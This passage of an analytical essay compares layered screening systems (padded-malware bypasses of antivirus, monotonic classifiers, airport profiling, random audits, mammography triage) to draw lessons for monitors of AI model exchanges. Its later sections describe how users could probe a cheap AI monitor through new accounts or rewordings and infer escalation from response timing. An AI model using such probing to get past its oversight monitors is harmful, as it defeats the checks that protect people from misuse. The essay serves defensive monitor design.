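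If a message is blocked by mistake, an administrator can submit it to Microsoft and have it allowed temporarily. By default, an entry for a domain, address, file or link lasts 30 days. Microsoft learns from the entry during that time, then removes or extends it. This seems a sensible response to the buildup of forgotten rules that Saini describes, but entries for spoofed senders never expire by default.

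## Malware detectors: scores that added content cannot lower

In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber showed that padding can also fool antivirus programs. Its researchers added text strings from a computer game to known malware files and tested them on CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry product that relied mainly on machine learning. The product then rated most of the files as safe, although their malicious code hadn't changed.

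CylancePROTECT scores each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign). Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that adding the strings raised the score of the WannaCry ransomware from −1,000 to 545 and that of the hacking tool Mimikatz from −799 to 998. In a wider test of 384 malicious files, about 84% evaded detection. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) says that the company's own tests put the success rate at 50%, and that an attacker would need little effort either way.

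### An allow list inside the score

The game mattered because Cylance had put certain families of programs on an allow list, apparently to stop false alarms about them. An allow list normally checks whether a file is a known one, but Cylance's worked by adjusting the file's score. The CERT Coordination Center writes that the product combined several models, used unusual design choices "to achieve a white-listing functionality", and relied too heavily on specific details of a file. A file that contained pieces of a trusted program could therefore get much of the score adjustment meant for the program itself.

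BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the technique was a universal bypass and said it got past one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances". Its statement doesn't mention an allow list. The company gives a longer explanation, quoted in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, which says that someone could manipulate one type of feature to lead the model to a wrong conclusion. A feature is any property of a file that a detector can measure, such as a string it contains or a system function it uses. The two accounts are compatible, because the allow list would explain why those features affected the result so much, and the company describes what happened once somebody copied them.

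The second fault was that the machine-learning model could give final approval to a file, even malware as well known as WannaCry. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product also used signatures (patterns taken from known malware) and hand-written rules, but that the model's verdict took precedence. When the researchers ran the padded malware on a computer with the product switched on, nothing stopped it.

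Cylance released a fix within days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, doubted that retraining would be simple, because the bias towards games was there to prevent false alarms.

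An allow list can keep out padded malware by storing a hash of each trusted file. The hash is a fingerprint computed from the whole file, so adding anything to the file changes the hash. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) used such a list in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*. It covered 2,648 Windows system files and approved 249 of the 4,162 harmless files in one test set, but none of the 10,000 in a later set to which they had not added Windows files. Because it recognises only exact copies, this kind of list is a very safe way to approve files, but it saves little work unless the same files keep coming back.

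### Malware with a valid signature

Software publishers sign their programs with a certificate, which a certificate authority issues after checking the publisher's identity. Most malware is unsigned, so a detector trained on past files will learn to treat a signature as evidence that a file is harmless.

Attackers have also learned to sign their malware. Microsoft gives the example of LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019, hit industrial companies, and carried a signature from a trusted authority. In many such cases, attackers impersonate a real registered business to trick an authority into giving them a certificate. This takes more effort than copying strings from a game, but it exploits the same weakness. Like a DKIM signature on an email, a signature on a program shows at best who published it, not whether it is harmless.

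### A score that can only rise

Padding works because some features lower a file's harm score. A one-way classifier, also called a monotonic classifier, has no such features. If x and x′ are two files, the definition is:

if x′ contains every feature of x, then score(x′) ≥ score(x)

Logistic regression, which adds up weights as the maximum entropy spam filter did, meets this condition if no weight is negative. Let xᵢ be 1 if the file has feature i and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

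score(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

The constant b is the same for all files. The proof that padding can't help takes two lines:

1. If x′ is x with some features added, score(x′) − score(x) is the sum of the weights of the added features, which is at least 0.
2. So if score(x) was at or above the threshold for flagging, score(x′) is too.

In the spam example, a one-way filter would have to give the harmless words a weight of 0 or more, so adding any number of them could not lower the message's score below 2.5.

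The same idea works for neural networks if the weights are non-negative in every layer. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with such a network, which padding can't defeat, and then loosens the restrictions to recover some accuracy. Jorgensen and colleagues' segment filter nearly follows the one-way rule, but words added inside a segment can still lower that segment's score.

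A one-way classifier can still use evidence that a file is benign if attackers can't add that evidence. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) use features that record when such evidence is absent. For example, their feature for a Microsoft signature is 1 if the signature is missing. Removing a signature is easy, but it raises the score. Adding a trusted signer's signature would lower the score, but they assume that malware authors can't do that.

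LockerGoga shows that this assumption is risky, but it doesn't necessarily break their classifier. They counted only signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and then checked the list by hand. A certificate obtained last week in the name of a little-known business would not count, but a key stolen from a company on the list would.

### What a one-way malware detector misses

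Incer and colleagues tested the idea on 1.1 million programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They first asked whether an attacker could easily change each kind of feature, and in which direction. An attacker can easily make malware open an extra file, for example, but can't easily stop ransomware from opening the files it encrypts. They dropped features that an attacker could change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000.

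Incer and colleagues trained each classifier on scans from before a given date, tested it on the next 40,000, and repeated this for five dates. On average, the one-way classifier caught 61.9% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless files. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% and wrongly flagged 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The difference looks larger in terms of misses, which rise by half, from 25.4% to 38.1%. Some of the difference comes from the dropped features and some from the one-way rule, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

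Whether the one-way classifier is worth using depends on how much malware attackers pad. Incer and colleagues describe the ordinary classifier as having "essentially no security against evasion attacks". If padded malware always gets past the ordinary classifier, the one-way classifier catches more overall only once attackers pad about 17% of malware.

### Flagging a file if either detector does

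A company can use both classifiers together. Incer and colleagues also ran both on every file and flagged the file if either one did. To keep the total false alarm rate near 1%, they had to make each classifier flag fewer files, so the one-way classifier caught less malware than it would have alone. The table gives averages over the five dates.

| Detector | Malware caught without padding | Malware caught whatever attackers add |
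|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | no guarantee |
| One-way | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Flag if either one does | about 75% | about 56% |

The combination catches as much ordinary malware as the ordinary classifier, and attackers can't use padding to hide the 56% that its one-way classifier detects. It does better than the one-way classifier alone unless attackers successfully pad more than about two thirds of all malware. Either classifier can block a file, but both must agree to approve one. Both therefore have to run on every file, which is practical for two small classifiers but would take far too much compute if one were a large language model.

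Microsoft adopted the idea quickly, adding its first one-way logistic regression models to the cloud service behind Microsoft Defender, its antivirus product, in late 2018. It later had three of them, which run alongside the ordinary models because they detect less malware on their own. Each month, one of the three protects an average of 200,000 devices from malware that no other model caught. This is good evidence that real attackers add harmless features to malware, or at least that these features mislead the ordinary models. Microsoft doesn't say how many false alarms the model adds, so it is hard to weigh them against the extra detections.

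Microsoft feeds the outputs of all its classifiers into another model that makes the final decision. The guarantee holds for that decision only if this model is also one-way. If a "safe" result from an ordinary classifier can offset a "malicious" result from a one-way classifier, padding can again lower the final score. One of the classifiers blocks malware that the others miss, so the final decision evidently doesn't always follow the majority, but this doesn't prove that the final model is one-way.

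### What attackers can still do

Attackers can remove or disguise a file's malicious features. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) treats this as the desired outcome, because it forces attackers to make their malware less malicious. That is somewhat optimistic, since a malware author can often replace one system function with another that does the same job, leaving the program just as harmful. Incer and colleagues handled one such case by merging two ways of loading the same function into a single feature. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) still lists removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

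The guarantee also fails if padding can lower a feature. Suppose a detector measures the *share* of a file that looks suspicious. If that share is 10% and the attacker doubles the file's length with harmless data, the share falls to 5%, and a one-way classifier can then give the file a lower score.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) reports a test of eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught. The one-way rule made a neural network less robust when it used a standard set of features, which includes many shares of this kind. The one-way network withstood the attacks on 71.5% of samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

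No attack beat either the one-way network or the ordinary network when they used 40 features picked for being hard to lower automatically. The ordinary network was much better at telling malware from harmless files (89.9% against 69.0% on a measure where guessing scores 50%). The choice of features seems to explain most of the resistance to attack. But the ordinary network's resistance is not proven, and each attack had only 60 seconds, so a patient attacker might do better.

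### When harmless evidence matters

The most basic limitation of a one-way classifier is that it has to score a harmless file at least as high as a malicious one if the harmless file has all the same features and more. If it catches the malware, it also raises a false alarm on the harmless file.

How often this happens depends on how many of an app's features the detector uses. Herzog and colleagues studied Android apps and found that 32% of malware was in this position when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features. The figure fell to 3% when the detector used every feature of an app, including ones that first appeared after training.

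Their own detector, MalSets, takes advantage of this. It turns each feature into 200 numbers, keeps the highest value in each of the 200 positions across the whole app, and adds these maximums using non-negative weights. An added feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. This applies the any-segment rule from spam filtering to single features, which are too small to contain padding alongside the harmful part.

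MalSets was tested on Google Play apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The strongest attacker knew the whole model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. This attacker got at least 95.7% of previously detected malware past every existing detector without a one-way rule except one, which let through 64.4%. MalSets and the other one-way detectors let none through.

Without attacks, MalSets had an F1 of 38.4%, against 48.1% for the same design without the one-way rule. That is a loss of a fifth. MonoGBT, an older one-way detector, lost 37% compared with its ordinary counterpart, and the one-way versions that Herzog and colleagues made of two other existing detectors lost 23% and 65%. (All of these scores are low, because the detectors had to keep up with three years of new apps after one year of initial training.)

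The gap narrows when the defender retrains the detectors. Herzog and colleagues had attackers pad all of the malware, and each month the detectors learned from 400 newly labelled apps, some of them padded. The version without the one-way rule recovered to 36.7%, only slightly behind MalSets. It fell to 30.3% when attackers kept adding code until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be sent for labelling. Retraining is therefore a viable alternative to the one-way rule, as it was for Lowd and Meek's spam filters, but it is weaker against attackers who also keep their apps from being sent for labelling.

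Language is a harder case than apps because later words often change the meaning of earlier ones. "How do I kill a child" is alarming, but "How do I kill a child process in Linux" is a routine computing question. If added words cannot lower a classifier's score, the second question must score at least as high as the first, so the classifier must either flag the harmless question or let the alarming one through. The same problem arises in long conversations where context rightly clears a request, which is why some classifiers need the whole conversation.

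But an attacker can also write the context, for example by claiming to be testing their own company's network. Incer and colleagues' treatment of signatures suggests a compromise in which only evidence that a user can't simply type, such as a verified employer, can lower the score. This would still produce false alarms on honest people who explain themselves well but have nothing that can be verified, so it is much better suited to a tier that escalates inputs than to one that blocks them.

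### Signatures that block first

Antivirus companies commonly run a check that takes little compute before the learned model. The check looks for signatures of known malware and blocks any file that matches one, so that file never reaches the model. Cylance did the opposite and gave its model's verdict precedence over the signatures.

Ponte and colleagues built such a system from about 2,700 public rules. The rules caught 23% of the malware in a test set from the same period as the training data and 34% in one from a later period. They then trained the model only on files that the rules had let through. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, it did roughly as well as a model trained on all the files, and better in some tests.

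The system was also harder to evade. The attack added pieces of harmless programs to malware, which could lower the model's score but couldn't remove the pattern that a rule had matched. Some of the added pieces also triggered rules. One rule ignored a harmless program when it was whole but matched it once the attack had cut it into pieces. Attackers would find this difficult to predict, since they would have to test every fragment against every rule.

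The weakness was false alarms, because the rules blocked 0.96% of harmless files in the first test set and 0.89% in the second. No setting of the model could bring the total false alarm rate below those figures, since those files never reached the model. Later tiers can't correct an early tier's mistakes, whether it approves a harmful input or blocks a harmless one.

Ponte and colleagues deliberately kept the worst rules, because tuning the rules on the training data might have made their system look better than it was. A company would remove them, so the floor could be much lower in practice. Some of the "harmless" files were also borderline, such as unwanted but legal software.

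Even so, a false positive rate of 0.9% would be far too high for an AI company. Among the million exchanges in the worked example, the rules would block about 9,000 harmless ones to stop perhaps 23 to 34 of the 100 harmful ones. If a match instead sent the exchange to the strong tier, that tier would have about 9,000 more to check, which adds at most 0.9 million units to a total of 6 million. Honest users would get an answer after a short delay, and padding still couldn't cancel a match.

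Another option is to let each rule add to a score. Ponte and colleagues suggest training a simple linear model on the rules' outputs, so that unreliable rules count for less. If its weights are also non-negative, the result is a one-way classifier, and an attacker can't offset a match by adding harmless content. A bad rule then adds only a few points, which aren't enough on their own for the system to block a file.

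## Airport passenger screening: predictable approval and random checks

In the late 1990s, over 500 million passengers a year boarded planes at US airports and checked about 750 million bags, but the airports had few machines that could find explosives in those bags. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Northwest Airlines therefore developed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) to choose whose bags to examine more closely. By April 1999, most airlines had adopted it voluntarily.

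The FAA's *Security of Checked Baggage on Flights Within the United States* (1999) explains that CAPS scored passengers on weighted criteria, using only information the airlines already had. It was meant to exclude "the great majority of passengers" from the extra measures. Everyone still went through the standard check, a metal detector for the passenger and an X-ray for carry-on bags. If we treat airport security as a cascade, the score and the standard check are the weak tier, and the closer search is the strong tier. CAPS in effect approved anyone it didn't select, because screeners would search them more closely only if they set off the metal detector or something showed up on the X-ray.

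### Learning whom the profile approves

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for an MIT course, argues that a terrorist group can find out whom a profiling system approves without learning what is in the profile. The group sends a member on an ordinary flight with nothing illegal on him. If security picks him for a closer search, the group tries someone else. Once a member repeatedly gets only the standard check, the group sends him with a weapon.

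In their example, an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers closely. If it chooses all of them at random, an attacker faces an 8% chance of a close search on every flight, whatever the attacker's group does. If it chooses 6% by profile and 2% at random, a group member the profile has already approved faces only a 2% chance.

Chakrabarti and Strauss then assume that a close search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the standard check 25% of the time. They chose both numbers arbitrarily. The chance of catching him is:

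- with random choice: 75% × 8% + 25% × 92% = 29%
- with the profile, once the group has found an approved member: 75% × 2% + 25% × 98% = 26%

The gap is small because the standard check makes most of the arrests in both cases.

One uneventful flight doesn't prove that the profile approves someone, because CAPS compared each passenger with the others on the same plane. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each setting they tried. Even profiles that were very good at telling attackers from other passengers did worse than random choice once the group required four flights without a close search before attacking, and they were no help once it required six.

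However, the simulation doesn't count the members the group had to reject. In the best profile the paper describes, attackers score 70 out of 100 on average and other passengers 20, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. I estimate that only about one attacker in six would score low enough to stay out of the top 6%, so a group would need around six members to find one.

The argument depends on the profile staying the same between the test flights and the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss think it did, because the Justice Department reviewed it only from time to time. The argument also assumes that test flights carry little risk, which is true if police have no grounds to arrest an unarmed traveller, and that passengers can tell whether the system picked them.

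That last condition mostly didn't hold in 1999. CAPS only affected checked bags, and Business Travel News' *Washington Wire* (1999) reports the FAA's view that most passengers wouldn't know whether it had selected their bags. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, selection could also lead to a body search or a hand search of carry-on bags, which passengers would easily notice. The closer search became more thorough, but attackers could also learn more about the profile from it.

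The FAA had partly foreseen the problem and included some random selection from the start, so that a criminal who thought he knew how to get around CAPS might still be picked. Attackers could also realistically take test flights. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* says that al Qaeda's agents took surveillance flights inside the United States before the attacks, though it doesn't say they were studying who got selected.

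### When profiling still helps

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, put the argument into a more general model. Rearranged slightly, it says:

chance of stopping an attacker = p₁ + s × (p₂ − p₁)

Here p₁ is the chance that the standard check stops him, p₂ is the chance that the closer search does, and s is the chance that he gets the closer search. If the profile picks him with probability C, and security also searches a random share r of the passengers the profile doesn't pick, then s = C + (1 − C) × r. Test flights work by reducing C to 0, which leaves s = r.

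Their main reply to Chakrabarti and Strauss is that a test flight can also deter an attacker by showing him that the profile picks him. Suppose the standard check stops 20% of attackers, the closer search stops 85%, and the profile picks a lone attacker 60% of the time, with no random selection. He will attack only if he has at least a 25% chance of success. Without a test flight, his chance is 60% × 15% + 40% × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. With a test flight, he has a 60% chance of learning that he is picked, in which case he gives up because his chance of success would be only 15%. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Overall, he succeeds 40% × 80% = 32% of the time, compared with 41% without the test flight.

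This is a good point about lone attackers, but the example reverses with two. If the profile judges them independently, it has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of approving at least one, and the pair succeeds 51% of the time. A group of five succeeds 74% of the time. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for groups, and they doubt that groups are so large or that intelligence services would fail to connect the members. Both doubts are reasonable for terrorists. Their reply also depends on how easily failure deters an attacker, which they call the hardest number to estimate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2017 that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had no data on the deterrent effect of any of its aviation security measures.

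The model also shows that selecting the right people is useless if the closer search is no better than the standard one. Before the September 11 attacks, for example, airlines selected nine of the 19 hijackers, two of them because of inadequate identification. But selection only meant that the airline scanned a passenger's checked bags for explosives or held the bags until the passenger had boarded. Nobody had to search the hijackers themselves or their carry-on bags more closely. The 9/11 Commission (2004) says that selected passengers' carry-on bags had received extra screening until 1997, and that this ended mainly because of concerns about discrimination and delays.

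The handover between tiers can also fail. The federal audit *Security of Checked Baggage on Flights Within the United States* (July 1999), which has the same title as the FAA's proposal, found that CAPS correctly selected the auditors' testers but that some selected passengers didn't get the additional checks.

Profiling helps most when the closer search is much better than the standard one and attackers can't easily test the profile. Martonosi and Barnett guess that a profile might pick half of all attackers. Under that assumption, Chakrabarti and Strauss's formula implies that the profile would catch 51% of attackers who haven't tested the system and 26% of those who have, compared with 29% for random choice. The profile would then catch more attackers overall unless at least about 88% of them had found an approved member first. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore go too far in saying that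 any such profile must be less secure than random choice. But the attackers who test the system may well be the most dangerous.

According to both papers, improving the check everyone goes through is especially valuable. Martonosi and Barnett start from p₁ = 20%, p₂ = 50% and C = 50%, which stops 35% of attackers. To raise that to 40%, an airport could improve the standard check by 5 percentage points (if the closer search, which includes it, improves equally), the rest of the closer search by 10 points, or the profile by about 17 points. The first tier is similarly worth improving in any cascade where it approves most inputs.

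### Testing an AI monitor

The assumptions behind Carnival Booth fit AI monitors better than airports. A user sees a refusal immediately, the monitor usually stays the same from one request to the next, and a test takes seconds instead of a flight. The attacker doesn't need a group, because each new account or rewording of the request works like another member, much as spammers send test messages to a webmail filter. Martonosi and Barnett's doubts about group size are therefore little reassurance here. Deterrence is also weaker, since a failed attempt leads to a refusal or a lost account rather than imprisonment.

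The company has one advantage over an airport, because an attacker who tests the monitor with real harmful requests leaves evidence each time the monitor refuses one. A passenger who tests airport screening while unarmed leaves no such evidence. Linking accounts through payment cards or phone numbers makes the evidence more useful, but the attacker can respond by testing with milder requests that resemble the real one.

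Hiding the cheap tier's decisions would help, but it isn't easy. If only the strong tier can refuse a request, the user doesn't directly see whether the cheap tier escalated it. The response time may still reveal this, because the strong tier is usually much slower, as the judge in *SilentCall* was. A company could also answer first and check later, but any harmful answer would then reach the user before the check.

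Choosing which exchanges to check purely at random would be a mistake for an AI company. In the worked example, the strong tier checks 5% of exchanges and catches 90% of the harmful ones it sees. If the company picked that 5% at random, it would catch only 4.5% of harmful exchanges. The cascade still catches 36% after attackers have raised the cheap tier's miss rate to 60%, and random choice catches more only if they raise it above 95%. Padding raised the miss rate of one of the Hotmail filters to roughly that level, so the company would benefit from adding some random checks while keeping the ones the cheap tier chooses.

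### What random audits catch

A random audit is a full check of a randomly chosen share of the inputs that the cheap tier would have approved. Suppose the company audits a share r of them, and an audit detects a harmful input with probability d. Each harmful input that fools the cheap tier then has a chance r × d of being caught, and a chance 1 − rd of escaping. The chance that n such inputs all escape is (1 − rd)ⁿ, so:

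chance of catching the attacker at least once in n attempts = 1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ

With r = 2%, d = 80% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.984⁵⁰, or about 55%. I set d below the strong tier's usual 90% because inputs that fool one check are probably harder for the next one to catch.

The table gives the chance for other audit rates and the cost of auditing that share of the 950,000 exchanges the cheap tier approves in the worked example.

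| Audit rate | Extra cost in units | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 million | 0.8% | 8% | 33% | 80% |
| 2% | 1.9 million | 1.6% | 15% | 55% | 96% |
| 10% | 9.5 million | 8% | 57% | 98% | almost 100% |

Random audits take few resources and help defend against people who need many attempts, such as someone using an AI model throughout a long project. They do almost nothing to stop someone who needs only one answer. Unlike a profile, they don't become weaker as an attacker learns more, because the selection has no pattern to learn.

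The formula assumes that the strong tier has an independent 80% chance of detecting each attempt it checks. In practice, detection may depend on the attacker's wording. If the tier always catches 80% of attackers when it checks their inputs and never catches the rest, the chance of catching an attacker within 50 attempts falls to about 51%, and it can't exceed 80% however many attempts the attacker makes.

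The company also has to do more than refuse a request that an audit catches, because the attacker can send it again with a 98% chance of avoiding another audit. It needs to close the account or send everything from it to the strong tier, and preferably search for similar requests from other accounts. Even then, an attacker who uses a new account for each attempt loses only one account each time they are caught.

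### Why audits hardly measure rare misses

Auditing 1% of approved exchanges is a poor way to measure how much harm the cheap tier lets through. Only 5 of the 950,000 approved exchanges are harmful, so an audit of 9,500 will include 0.05 of them on average. Even if its auditors never made a mistake, the company would have to process about 20 million exchanges, on average, to find one.

After attackers raise the cheap tier's miss rate to 60%, it approves 60 harmful exchanges, and the audit finds 0.6 of them on average. The audit has a 55% chance of finding none, compared with 95% before the attack, so an empty audit is only weak evidence about whether the attack has happened. Finding nothing in 9,500 checks is statistically compatible with up to about 300 harmful exchanges among the 950,000 approved, three times as many as the company's entire traffic contains.

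To find one of the 5 harmful exchanges on average, the company would have to raise the audit to 20% of approvals. That would use 19 million units, more than three times as many as the cascade uses. Someone would also have to sort through the false alarms. If the strong tier wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, even the 1% audit produces about 95 false alarms and an average of 0.05 real finds.

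### Planted test items

A company can plant harmful items itself and count how many get through, instead of searching for rare misses. If it sends 200 harmful test exchanges through the monitor, a cheap tier with a 5% miss rate will approve about 10, and one with a 60% miss rate will approve about 120, so the test is large enough to tell them apart. It costs less than 20,000 units, or about a third of 1% of the cascade's total cost.

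Airports already test X-ray screeners with fake threats. Threat image projection, or TIP, adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it, then displays a message that it was a test. At many airports in the European Union, screeners who miss too many fake threats must complete extra training and pass a test before they can return to work.

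The results depend heavily on how realistic the fake threats are. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fake threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic, either because the image looked wrong or because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way (a gun on top of a small purse, for example). They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners would probably detect less than 88% of real threats.

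Tests by people trying to get past screening can give very different results. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, 70 well-designed attempts revealed a very high miss rate that 9,500 random audits could easily fail to detect.

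An AI company should therefore plant many different kinds of harmful requests, including both ordinary ones and ones that skilled attackers have already adapted to get past its cheap tier. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large, representative library of fake threats for much the same reason.

Planted items can also make human screeners better at their jobs. People often miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. One experiment added test displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where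 it was. This raised the share of other targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms.

But the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, and when the test displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* offers conflicting evidence, describing earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. These are laboratory results, so the gain at a real checkpoint could be smaller.

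This effect matters for any human reviewers in the last tier of an AI monitor, who may otherwise see hundreds of harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Boredom doesn't affect a classifier, so in the low-compute tier, planted items are useful only for measuring performance and as new training examples.

The measurement also has to be reported and kept secret, and US airports have had trouble with both. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), nearly 14% of airports sent the TSA no TIP results in the 2013 financial year. Some new X-ray machines had run with TIP switched off because of software problems. In October 2016, the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data.

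The TSA also tests screeners by sending people through checkpoints with banned items. When it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had with local testers. TSA officials suspected that the local tests weren't staying secret, and several airports said they struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. An AI company can make the same mistake by training its cheap tier on items that it later uses to test that tier. The measured miss rate will then be lower than the one attackers face.

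## Mammography: cheap approval where nobody tries to deceive the filter

Attackers study email filters, antivirus programs and airport checks and adapt to them, so these systems miss some threats through ordinary error and others because attackers deceive them. Breast cancer screening has only ordinary misses, because nobody gains by getting a tumour past the software, and the woman being examined wants her doctors to find any tumour she has.

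Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, usually about every two years. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each examination, since the second may spot a cancer the first overlooked. Double reading takes up a lot of radiologists' time in countries short of them, and nearly all of that time goes on healthy women. In Norway, for example, radiologists find cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 examinations. Software that scores mammograms could take over some of the work as the cheap tier, with radiologists as the expensive one.

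### Software that chooses the number of readers

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. One group got standard double reading. In the other, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also display marks around suspicious spots. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

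The software could not approve anything, and the counts in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) confirm that no image went unread. Of the 53,043 women in the AI group, 3,800 scored 10 and got two readers. Another 368 got no score and were also sent to two readers, which is a sensible default when an automated tier fails. Radiologists also gave 2,023 difficult cases two more readings each. One reading for every woman plus these extra readings makes 61,257, close to the 61,248 the trial recorded.

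The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings than the control group, which needed 109,692. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) had reported a 44.3% cut in the interim results, which covered the first 80,000 women. This design can't save much more than half of the work, because one person still has to read every image.

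*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. It counts interval cancers as missed, meaning cancers that doctors diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | AI group | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
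| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of over 20%, and it narrowly did.

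The rise in sensitivity is significant but somewhat overstates the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. The extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, even if interval cancers had not fallen. Some of those extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, with no harm from the delay. The trial also can't separate the effect of removing a reader from the effect of the marks, which help the remaining radiologist.

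### Reporting images as normal without a reader

The interim results also suggest what would have happened if the software had been able to approve examinations on its own. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000. If radiologists had not read any of these examinations, there would have been about 81% fewer readings than in the control group.

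A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this rule with the same version of Transpara. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software reported exams scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. All 31,301 women also got standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same images, and the software's approvals put nobody at risk.

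*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. A program called Vara tagged some examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them all. The paper then calculates what the results would have been if nobody had read the tagged ones.

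In the largest test, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of Vara on 1,017,208 past examinations from Norway and tried several thresholds (*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*).

| Study | Approved by software alone | Cancers found by radiologists that this would miss | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, if scores of 1 to 7 had gone unread | 76% | 6 of 244 (2.5%) | 81% |
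| Spain | 64% | 11 of 252 (4.4%) | 64% |
| Germany, calculated | 57% | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) | 57% |
| Norway, lowest threshold | 50% | 21 of 5,977 (0.4%) | 50% |
| Norway, second threshold | 70% | 107 of 5,977 (1.8%) | 70% |
| Norway, third threshold | 80% | 200 of 5,977 (3.4%) | 80% |
| Norway, highest threshold | 90% | 423 of 5,977 (7.1%) | 90% |

The Spanish AI method still found more cancers than standard reading (228 against 198). The gain came from the images that radiologists read with AI support. If they had also read the approved images and caught the 11 cancers there, the total would have been 239, so approval missed nearly 5% of the cancers that the method could have found. The method also recalled more women for further tests (5.5% against 4.8%).

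Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional image. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the share of work saved for each type of image, from which one can calculate that the software missed about one cancer per 1,000 approved tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 approved mammograms. The mammogram rate is close to the Swedish one but is based on only two cancers. A company that lets a tier that uses little compute approve inputs should check each type of input separately, since the average miss rate can be low even when the rate for one type is high.

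Approval can also prevent false alarms. The German radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and only 45 of them had cancer. If the radiologists had not read those examinations, the recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above it, instead of 17.6%.

### The ordinary cost of approval

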